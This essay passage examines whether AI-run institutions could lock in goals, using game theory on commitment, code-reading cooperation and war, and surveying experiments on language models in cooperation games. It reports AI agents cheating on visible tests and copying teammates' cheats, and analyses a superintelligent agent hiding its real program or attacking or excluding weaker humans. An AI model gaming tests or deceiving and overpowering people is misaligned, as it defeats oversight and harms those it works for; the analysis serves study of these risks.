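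*AGI and Lock-in* proposes briefing the copies in different ways, which would expose some shared flaws. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests was accepted. Without such a sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. If only some copies on a panel had read the sentence, they would probably have disagreed with the others.

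Using several different designs of AI would help more, because a flaw in one might be absent from another. A panel that included Claude Opus 5.5 would have had at least one member that reported the faulty test. The panel would need a rule that let a minority stop a decision, since the other members could outvote the one that objected. Vaid's experiments suggest that dissent can greatly reduce cheating if it comes early. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning.

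Using diverse designs can make it harder for an agent to preserve one exact goal. Designs that differ enough to have different flaws may also interpret the goal differently, and the institution then has to decide which interpretation to follow. Giving each design a veto over changes would avoid some of these disputes, but it would also make the institution slow to respond to an emergency.

### What human history implies for machines

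History gives strong reasons to doubt that anyone can control the distant future by leaving instructions to successors who have aims of their own. Whether this applies to machine-run institutions depends on which causes of failure they would share with human institutions. Elkins and colleagues find that a coup roughly doubles a constitution's risk of ending and that defeat in war raises it by about half. Loyal AI staff would make coups much less likely but would not prevent defeat by a stronger rival, so an institution without worldwide dominance would still face one of the main dangers to human governments.

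The lesson about flexibility applies only partly to machines. Human constitutions have to change because the world does, and because the people living under them come to want different things. A machine-run institution would also have to adapt to a changing world, but it could in principle revise its methods and keep its goal. Human constitutions rarely separate the two so cleanly. The experiments on AI agents suggest that machines don't automatically separate them either, since an agent that learned from its teammates a way to pass a test also stopped following its instructions.

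It would be wrong, then, to use the failure rate of constitutions, a few per cent a year, as an estimate for an institution run by well-aligned AI. It would also be wrong to assume a rate of one in a million, because evidence for such a low rate is extremely hard to get. If an institution has a constant yearly risk r of failing, the chance that it lasts T years without failing is e^(−rT), which is below 5 per cent only when r is greater than about 3/T. A century without a failure would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to about 3 per cent a year. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a million would take about 3 million years without a failure.

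Running 3 million copies of the institution for one year each would not be equivalent to running one for 3 million years, because the copies would share any design flaws and none would be old enough to reveal problems that take centuries to develop. Simulations could cover long periods quickly, but they would include only the kinds of crisis that their designers, human or artificial, had imagined.

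## When capable agents can bind themselves to cooperate

An institution could lose to a rival even if its AI staff never drifted from its goal. Several such institutions can choose the long-run future together only if they stop competing over it, which is why Assadi counts strong coordination among the conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.

A compromise would give each power some control. Suppose one power wants forests, another wants cities, and they agree to split the land. Each then decides what covers its half. If they run an endless arms race instead, weapons factories may cover all of the land, regardless of what either power wanted.

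### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and each gets one of four payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two self-interested players who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

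If they meet repeatedly, a player who defects today may lose by it later. Let δ, the continuation weight, be how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the player is impatient or if the game may end soon. Suppose both players start by cooperating, and each will defect for ever once the other has defected. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

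3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2

This is easy to satisfy. If the players care equally about every round, an even chance of another round after each one is enough. But the threshold rises with the temptation to defect. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 100 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.98. Slow detection raises the threshold too. If a player could defect for ten rounds before the other noticed, the condition would be δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, so δ would have to be at least 0.93.

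An agent with goals for the distant future might be almost perfectly patient and still have a short effective horizon. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance each round that one side gains a decisive advantage, after which earlier cooperation makes no difference. Then δ is at most 0.4. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 in total and defecting about 5.7, so both sides defect. Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both will defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

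Repeated interaction doesn't help agents cooperate if a defection destroys the victim. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. However much they care about the future, neither can rely on retaliating later, because the victim would be dead. Superintelligent agents would be in the same position if one could permanently disable another with a surprise attack.

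### Many stable outcomes

The folk theorem generalises the result about repeated games. If the players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In this game that minimum is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because permanent mutual defection would give it only 1, and the arrangement is stable if δ is at least about 0.84. Permanent mutual defection is also stable, however patient the players are.

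The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the bad outcomes, because an agent that correctly expects everyone else to defect does best by defecting too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that players of a repeated game also need suitable expectations, which a norm such as tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) can provide. An agent that could shape those expectations early might have a lasting effect on which outcome everyone reached.

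### Why rational agents might still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational sides should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning it all in a fight, and fighting costs each side $20. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of what is at stake, both prefer peace if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

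One obstacle is private information. If each side is sure that it would win, each values a fight at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. Before they went to war in 1904, Russia thought Japan was too weak to attack, while Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Japan could have announced that its army was better than the Russians thought, but the Russians had no reason to believe it. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

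The other obstacle is that the two sides may be unable to commit to keeping the peace, which can cause a war even when both know everything. Suppose they are fighting over $100, war would cost each side $20, and attacking first gives A an 80 per cent chance of winning and B a 70 per cent chance. A would need at least $60 to give up the chance of a surprise attack, and B would need at least $50. That adds up to $110, so no division of the $100 would satisfy both.

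A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year, so holding it forever is worth 10. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war next year or later with probability only 0.2. War costs each side 1.

- If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and A expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.
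- If B waits, A can give it everything this year, worth 1. From next year A will leave B only enough to prevent a war, which is 0.1 a year. In total B gets 1.9.
- If they could fix B's share at 65 per cent for ever, B would get 6.5 and A would get 3.5.

Both prefer the permanent split to war, but B attacks because A can't bind itself to respect the split once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that B may attack even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept. The same problem can arise when a concession would itself make the other side more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more.

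Powell (2006) argues that disputes over something indivisible, such as a throne, are really commitment problems too. The rivals could draw lots for it if the loser would honour the result.

Advanced AI could make commitment harder by shifting power quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before anyone succeeds. In the example above, a smaller or slower shift would leave B with less reason to attack.

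Technology could also reduce both obstacles. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without revealing where they are. Assadi suggests that cryptography might someday let a state prove such a claim without revealing anything else. He also describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. Deposits could work for pollution, but none is large enough to deter an agent that could take over the world by cheating.

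### Reading one another's code

Yudkowsky has argued that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, even if someone tried to play them against each other. A common argument for this view is that machines could prove what they will do by showing one another their code. If Yudkowsky is right, several superintelligent agents could meet the main condition for lock-in, a dominant coalition, without any of them conquering the rest.

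*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how players could bind themselves to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects if they differ. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

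Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support about as wide a range of outcomes as the folk theorem allows in repeated games. Readable code can therefore replace repetition, but the players still have to settle on one of many possible outcomes, some of which are unequal.

Checking for an exact copy is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one program would make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

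Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

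In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show that this still works when the programs search only for proofs up to some large fixed length. When they put the puzzle to about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would defect. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect seems nicer but does worse. Two copies of it both defect, because the self-fulfilling proof here is a proof of defection.

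So an agent must be willing to cooperate, and its opponent must be able to verify this. FairBot, for example, defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. Partial knowledge can still help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that the more programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium.

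Present-day AI systems are hard to analyse in this way because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) extends the theory to agents described by adjustable numbers. In its simplest model, an agent's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and its opponent's. With the payoffs above, if both agents start out cooperating half the time, self-interested learning moves them towards cooperation only if the opponent's number affects this chance more than 3/7 as much as the agent's own number does. When the agents also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, they didn't reliably reach cooperation. The model also assumes that each agent can see all of the other's numbers.

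Assadi doubts that future AI systems will necessarily understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. An agent could also show its rivals one program and run another. To rule this out, the rivals would have to inspect its hardware and might have to search for hidden copies elsewhere. Greater intelligence would help an agent hide a program as much as it would help its rivals find it. So I think near-perfect cooperation among superintelligent agents is possible, but I wouldn't assume it.

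### Treaties that machines enforce

People make contracts with strangers because a government will punish whoever breaks them. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on rivalry between great powers, argues that AI could enforce agreements between countries. The American states gave military power to a federal government that could enforce agreements among them, but rival world powers have never trusted anyone with enough force to bind them. The essay suggests that they might trust an AI if they had strong guarantees that it would follow agreed rules. The AI could also check each side's secrets without revealing them to the other.

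*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which each state keeps its own AI agents but designs them to refuse instructions that would breach a particular treaty. The other states would have to verify the design and make sure that no unrestricted agents existed. Verification is already difficult for simpler agreements. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international ban with inspections, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

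If rivals build an enforcer together, each may try to hide a flaw in it. Assadi cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write malicious code that looks innocent to expert readers. In the 2015 contest's scenario, two countries had to check that objects due for dismantling were real nuclear warheads. The winning program passed its tests but could still accept an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes. Stricter programming languages might have blocked that trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what a shared program would do.

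A trustworthy enforcer would solve the problem in the earlier example, because A would accept a permanent limit on its share to avoid a war. But the two sides would have to finish building the enforcer before the balance of power shifted. It would also need enough force to defeat any member that rebelled, which would make it a kind of world government. If it lasted as long as the institution described in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, its founders would have real control over the long run, but any mistake in the treaty might last as long.

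### Threats and races to commit

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* says that credible commitments could help AI systems avoid the failures of human diplomacy, but warns that they could also make threats more practical and so destroy a great deal of value.

In the dispute over $100, suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets $69. B does best to accept $31, since a fight is worth only $30 to it. But B would like to do the same to A, so each wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that such races could lead agents to commit too early, with disastrous results.

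The danger is easy to calculate if each side must decide without seeing what the other has done. Assume they split the money evenly if neither commits, and fight if both do. Let q be the probability that the other side commits. Committing and not committing are equally good if

30q + 69(1 − q) = 31q + 50(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.95. If both sides commit with this probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they fight about 90 per cent of the time. If each demanded $60 instead of $69, q would be 0.5 and they would fight 25 per cent of the time. Two perfectly rational agents can therefore waste most of what they could have gained by agreeing, and they waste more when their demands are greedier.

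Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone else's malicious behaviour. Such an agent gives in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse, which makes it a good target for threats. A reputation for never giving in would protect it, but never giving in is also a commitment, and two agents with this policy may disagree about which demands are threats and which are fair.

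A waiting period might help, if each agent could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own before the period ended. The agents would have to accept this rule before the race began. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that superintelligent agents would escape these races easily. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw, and now argues only that the paper's proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Superintelligent agents may well find a better solution, but an agent could commit itself before it was intelligent enough to see the danger.

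### Cooperation between unequal agents

A strong agent has less reason to cooperate with a weak one. Let c be what the strong agent gives up each round by cooperating, b what it gains each round from the weak agent's cooperation, and h the harm the weak agent can do each round in retaliation. The strong agent gets b − c per round while cooperation lasts. If it defects, it gets b once and then loses h in every later round. It therefore does best to cooperate if

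(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − δh/(1 − δ), or δ(b + h) ≥ c

In the game between equals, c was 2 and b + h was 4, so the threshold is again one half. But if b + h is less than c, cooperation isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is. Suppose that cooperating with humans means leaving them resources that would be worth 1 a year to a superintelligent agent. Their work is worth 0.3 to the agent, and they could do 0.2 of damage. The agent does better to defect even if it cares about the distant future as much as the present. If it could satisfy them with resources worth 0.1, it would do better to cooperate as long as δ was at least 0.2.

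That result assumes that the weak agent survives to retaliate. Suppose the strong agent could instead eliminate it at a one-off loss of 5 and take over resources worth 1 a round, while peaceful cooperation brings in 0.9 a round. Peace is at least as good as attacking only if 5(1 − δ) ≥ 0.1, which means δ ≤ 0.98. A more patient agent attacks, because the extra 0.1 a round eventually outweighs the initial loss. So although patience supports cooperation between equals, it can make a strong agent more likely to attack a weak one.

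Even when peace is better for both, the weak agent may get very little from it. In Fearon's model, a side that can dictate terms demands as much as its opponent will accept without fighting. If humans had a 5 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do them harm equal to 10 per cent of the value of what was at stake, they would accept a settlement that gave them nothing.

Reading code doesn't remove this disadvantage, because people can't publish the source code of their brains and so may be unable to give the kind of proof that FairBot requires. They could, however, make their laws and institutions easier to inspect. Always cooperating doesn't help either. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against a program that always cooperates, since it loses nothing by doing so.

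Several superintelligent agents could therefore cooperate perfectly and leave humans out. Suppose two of them each hold 49.5 per cent of the world's resources and humans hold the other 1 per cent. The two can keep the peace between themselves and still split the humans' share, because humans can't punish either of them enough to deter it. The folk theorem doesn't protect humans, since it guarantees a player only what the others can't take away. Humans could still do well if one of the powerful agents cared about them, because that agent would bargain for their welfare too.

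## Whether more intelligent players cooperate more

If intelligence made agents more cooperative in general, superintelligent agents would probably avoid conflict with one another, and they might treat humans well even when they gained nothing by it. But intelligence might only help an agent recognize when cooperation benefits it. In that case, humans could rely on a superintelligent agent only if it cared about them or while it benefited from cooperating with them.

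Experiments on people and AI models can help show whether intelligence makes players more cooperative in general or only helps them see when cooperation benefits them. In games where defecting earns more, more intelligent players should cooperate more if the first is true and less if the second is.

### People with higher test scores

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had students with higher and lower intelligence scores play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in separate groups. If both players cooperated, each got 48 units, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

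At first, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Small differences in how players responded to a partner who had just cooperated added up over many rounds to produce this gap.

Each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 units each. A player who defected from the start against someone who then never cooperated again could expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable whenever the chance of another round is at least 8 per cent, so players didn't need to look far ahead to see that cooperating would earn them more.

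When the experimenters lowered the chance of another round, the difference between the more and less intelligent groups disappeared, which suggests that the more intelligent players were not simply fonder of cooperating in general. The experimenters also sorted players by personality, and found that agreeableness and conscientiousness affected cooperation only temporarily, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted.

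Intelligence had a strong effect on cooperation in games where a player could gain immediately by breaking an arrangement but lose later as a result. One explanation is that people who score lower on intelligence tests more often fail to follow a plan they understand, which psychologists call goal neglect. In one test of this, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letter on the right until a minus sign appears, which means they should switch to the left. Lower scorers tend to ignore the sign, even though they can state the rule when asked.

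Such mistakes do a lot of damage when players don't forgive. Suppose two players each plan to cooperate until the other defects, and each defects by mistake with probability ε in any round. The chance that they get through n rounds without a mistake is

(1 − ε)²ⁿ

An unforgiving agreement between two players ends at the first mistake. If each player makes a mistake with probability ε in each round, the agreement has a 92 per cent chance of lasting four rounds when ε is 1 per cent, and a 66 per cent chance when ε is 5 per cent. Over very long periods, even players who rarely make mistakes would need to forgive them to keep cooperating. If each player makes an average of one mistake per million rounds, such an agreement has only a 14 per cent chance of lasting a million rounds.

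In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) later compared groups sorted by reasoning score with mixed groups. They gave 214 people in Heidelberg a 36-question reasoning test. About half then played in groups of similar scorers and the rest in mixed groups, for up to 42 repeated games with randomly chosen partners. In the first 20 games, groups of high scorers cooperated about 10 percentage points more than mixed groups did, and groups of low scorers cooperated about 22 points less than mixed groups did.

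The low scorers in this experiment learned to cooperate, but more slowly and less completely, so the decline in the earlier study may not be typical. Test scores didn't predict who would cooperate in the first round, which again suggests that high scorers learned faster which choices earned more, rather than starting with kinder intentions.

Mixing high and low scorers raised the low scorers' earnings and reduced the high scorers' earnings. In mixed groups, high scorers were also less likely to cooperate again with a partner who had just defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this harsher play with a model in which harsh strategies do better when partners make more mistakes.

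### Schools, twins and truck drivers

The economist Garett Jones compared 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, run at colleges and universities between 1959 and 2003, in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008). Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their school's average SAT, an American admissions test. The result held up under a variety of checks. But schools with high scores also tend to have richer students, and comparing whole schools can't easily separate the effect of intelligence from that of wealth.

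Studies of individual pairs avoid some of this problem. In 1999 Segal and Hershberger had pairs of twins play each other for 100 rounds, and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated. An older experiment by Terhune, with 150 rounds, found a correlation of only 0.1, which could have been due to chance.

An experiment by Burks and colleagues, which Proto and colleagues describe in their first paper, is harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence only helps people to see when cooperation pays. Trainee truck drivers played a trust game once, in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. Drivers with higher intelligence scores sent more, although a purely selfish partner would have returned nothing. When deciding how much to return, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not.

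A player who sends money first can profit if the partner is likely to return it, but the partner can't make money by returning it in a game that nobody will repeat. So intelligence may go with stronger reciprocity as well as better calculation. Alternatively, the drivers may have followed a habit that is useful in ordinary life, where people usually meet again, but in either case the high scorers were not unconditionally kind.

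### Language models and the chance of another round

Researchers can have older and newer AI models play the same game thousands of times. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments among ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and models from Google and OpenAI. Most tournaments began with two copies of each player. After each phase, players with above-average scores tended to gain copies and weak players lost them. The payoffs were the same as in the previous section's example, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable only if the chance of another round is at least one half.

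| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

When games were likely to end soon, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, which is the best choice in theory. It judged the game better than GPT-4o mini, which cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and the other 8 survivors used a strategy that starts every game by defecting. By then nearly all the players must have been getting about 1 point a round, whereas a population of cooperators would have got 3.

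When the game was likely to continue, newer models cooperated more than older ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the older models, cooperated only 63 per cent of the time when there was a 90 per cent chance of another round. However, the models were small, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once.

The models may also have memorized how to play from their training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros think memorization would have helped little, because the games had uncertain lengths and the opponents varied. Their argument is only partly convincing, since the payoffs were the standard textbook ones, and textbooks also explain that players should defect when a game will probably end soon.

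In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) lightly disguised the game by calling the choices L and R. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 what they would do in the first round and after each possible result. Four of the models always cooperated in the first round, Gemini usually did, and all five kept cooperating after both players had cooperated.

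The experimenters then varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1 to 50 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance rose, while Claude and Llama played the same way regardless. Claude defected after a partner exploited it, then cooperated again once both had defected. When Pal and colleagues played the models' strategies against one another in 15 tournaments, Claude's won 12. A player can therefore do well with a good fixed strategy as long as its opponents are mostly cooperative too.

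People cooperate much more when they will meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), humans cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner, but only 28.5 per cent of the time when partners kept changing. Most of the language models in the same comparison showed no such drop. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, and a Llama model cooperated more with changing partners. A model may therefore cooperate often because it fails to account for whether it will meet its partner again.

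### Games where defecting earns more

In the last round of a game with a known length, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Pal and colleagues had their five models play games of exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but didn't extend the same reasoning back to the ninth, while the other four models cooperated to the end.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. These three are among the newest in any of the experiments on strategic games described here, none of which covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that was either generous or exploitative.

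Average cooperation rates changed little between the older models (43 to 57 per cent) and the newer ones (52 to 57 per cent). But the newer models were better at telling partners apart. They cooperated with generous partners 91 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the older models, and with exploitative partners 18 per cent of the time.

The experimenters also tried a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated in only about 60 per cent of rounds, sometimes explaining that they wanted to match an unfriendly partner. The newer models always cooperated. They also differ from the older ones in training data, size and safety training, so reasoning ability may not be the whole cause, but the pattern is consistent with better players mainly seeing more clearly which choice earns more.

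In the last round against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, but not if the reputation was bad. All three had understood the harmony game perfectly, so they probably differed more in disposition than in reasoning ability.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two early language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people do and were slow to retaliate. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points in games played only once. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model, defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

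Gemini 3 Flash defected even with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, although people often blame such reasoning for results like this. The instruction to maximise points also matters, because a model that follows it in a one-off dilemma ought to defect.

### Selfish models with binding agreements

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can reward cooperation. They let the players meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts that transferred points between them. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

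| Rules | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| One game, no extra rules | 7 |
| New partners, with a detailed record of past games | 23 |
| New partners, with a simpler record | 32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contracts | 80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the simpler record allow full cooperation under the same standard of rational play, so such large differences are surprising. Giving the models more information about strangers made them cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn most. Payoffs then rose to 99 or 100 with repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to about 2 in games without any of these.

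This is the most encouraging result here for superintelligent agents that want to avoid a destructive contest with each other. The models had selfish instructions but still got most of the gains from cooperating, and they usually gave self-interest as their reason. However, the experimenters enforced every contract automatically, and rival agents could not count on such enforcement.

### Public goods

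In a public-goods game, each player can contribute to a shared pot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven copies of a model 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven shared one pot, each token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who contributed it, but everyone did better if everyone contributed. Each round, players could also choose to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

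| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than any of the ordinary models. Yet o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which is hard to explain if reasoning itself destroys cooperation. Despite its extra contributions, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens a round at high effort, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment is the likely reason, since it took one token from the punisher and three from the punished player.

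Free-riding wasn't obviously the clever choice either. Leaving rewards and punishments aside, a player gets 32 tokens a round if all seven contribute everything, 47.4 if it alone contributes nothing, and 20 if nobody contributes. If one free-rider would make everyone stop contributing for ever, contributing is at least as good when

32/(1 − δ) ≥ 47.4 + 20δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.56

where δ is again the continuation weight. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's two-player game the threshold was 0.5, so by this measure the public-goods game is only slightly harder.

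In practice, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone who did contribute. Larger groups also make more mistakes. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, two players have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 15 rounds without one, but seven players have only a 35 per cent chance.

Tewolde and colleagues make the fairest comparison between the two kinds of game because they tested the same models in both. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public-goods game, GPT-5.2 often contributed nothing in the first round, even when the same players would probably meet again.

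Models aren't always selfish in public-goods games. People usually start by contributing a fair amount and then contribute less as they notice free-riders. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of eleven models showed this decline, while seven contributed more at the end than at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model in that study either cooperated much more than the usual human rate of 20 to 50 per cent or never cooperated. It would therefore be unwise to put people and models on a single scale and extrapolate to superintelligence.

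Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, studied how training changes cooperation in seven families of small open-weight models. They compared the raw text predictors with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds, with a stated 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. In the public-goods game with the highest return, the raw models contributed 60 per cent of the time and the fully trained ones 42 per cent. With the lowest return, the figures were 57 and 31 per cent.

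The trained models responded more to the payoffs, but they also contributed less, even when the returns were good and the game was almost certain to continue. Players who understood their long-run interests should have been able to do better. Letting the models see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 11 percentage points for the fully trained models and about 1 for the raw models, averaged over six games. This kind of training isn't the same as intelligence, but the result shows that a model can become more sensitive to incentives and still get stuck in a bad outcome.

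### Rivalry between teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory that people became cooperative because they both met repeatedly and belonged to rival groups. They formed two teams of three agents from each of three small models. The Qwen3 and Phi-4 agents cooperated most when they met repeatedly, played against both team-mates and rivals, and had team scores to think about. The third model, Cogito, did not fit this pattern, and Tonini and Galke suggest it may have understood the game less well.

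The result is weaker evidence about rivalry than it seems, since the agents may have cooperated more because their goals had changed. In the combined condition, the instructions told agents to seek a high team score as well as a high personal one. Two team-mates earn 6 points for the team if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperating with a team-mate is therefore the best move for an agent that cares about the team score, and 6 of the 15 matches were between team-mates.

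### When one player is much more capable

The players in all these experiments had equal power, and neither could disable the other or take its points by force. The stakes were tiny. The Heidelberg players earned about 23 euros each, and the models earned nothing they could keep. The gap in ability was also small, with IQs in the mixed groups ranging from about 76 to 127. None of these experiments tested an agent far more capable than its partners, which is the case that matters most for humans.

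The closest human evidence is discouraging. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players their own and their partners' scores on a test of cognitive ability. Higher scorers became less cooperative once they knew that their partner had a lower score. They may have expected more mistakes, or thought that a weaker player would be easier to exploit. If a superintelligent agent were wary of human mistakes, humans could reduce them by letting reliable AI systems carry out their side of an agreement, but that wouldn't help if the agent was looking for someone to exploit.

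### Intelligence and goals

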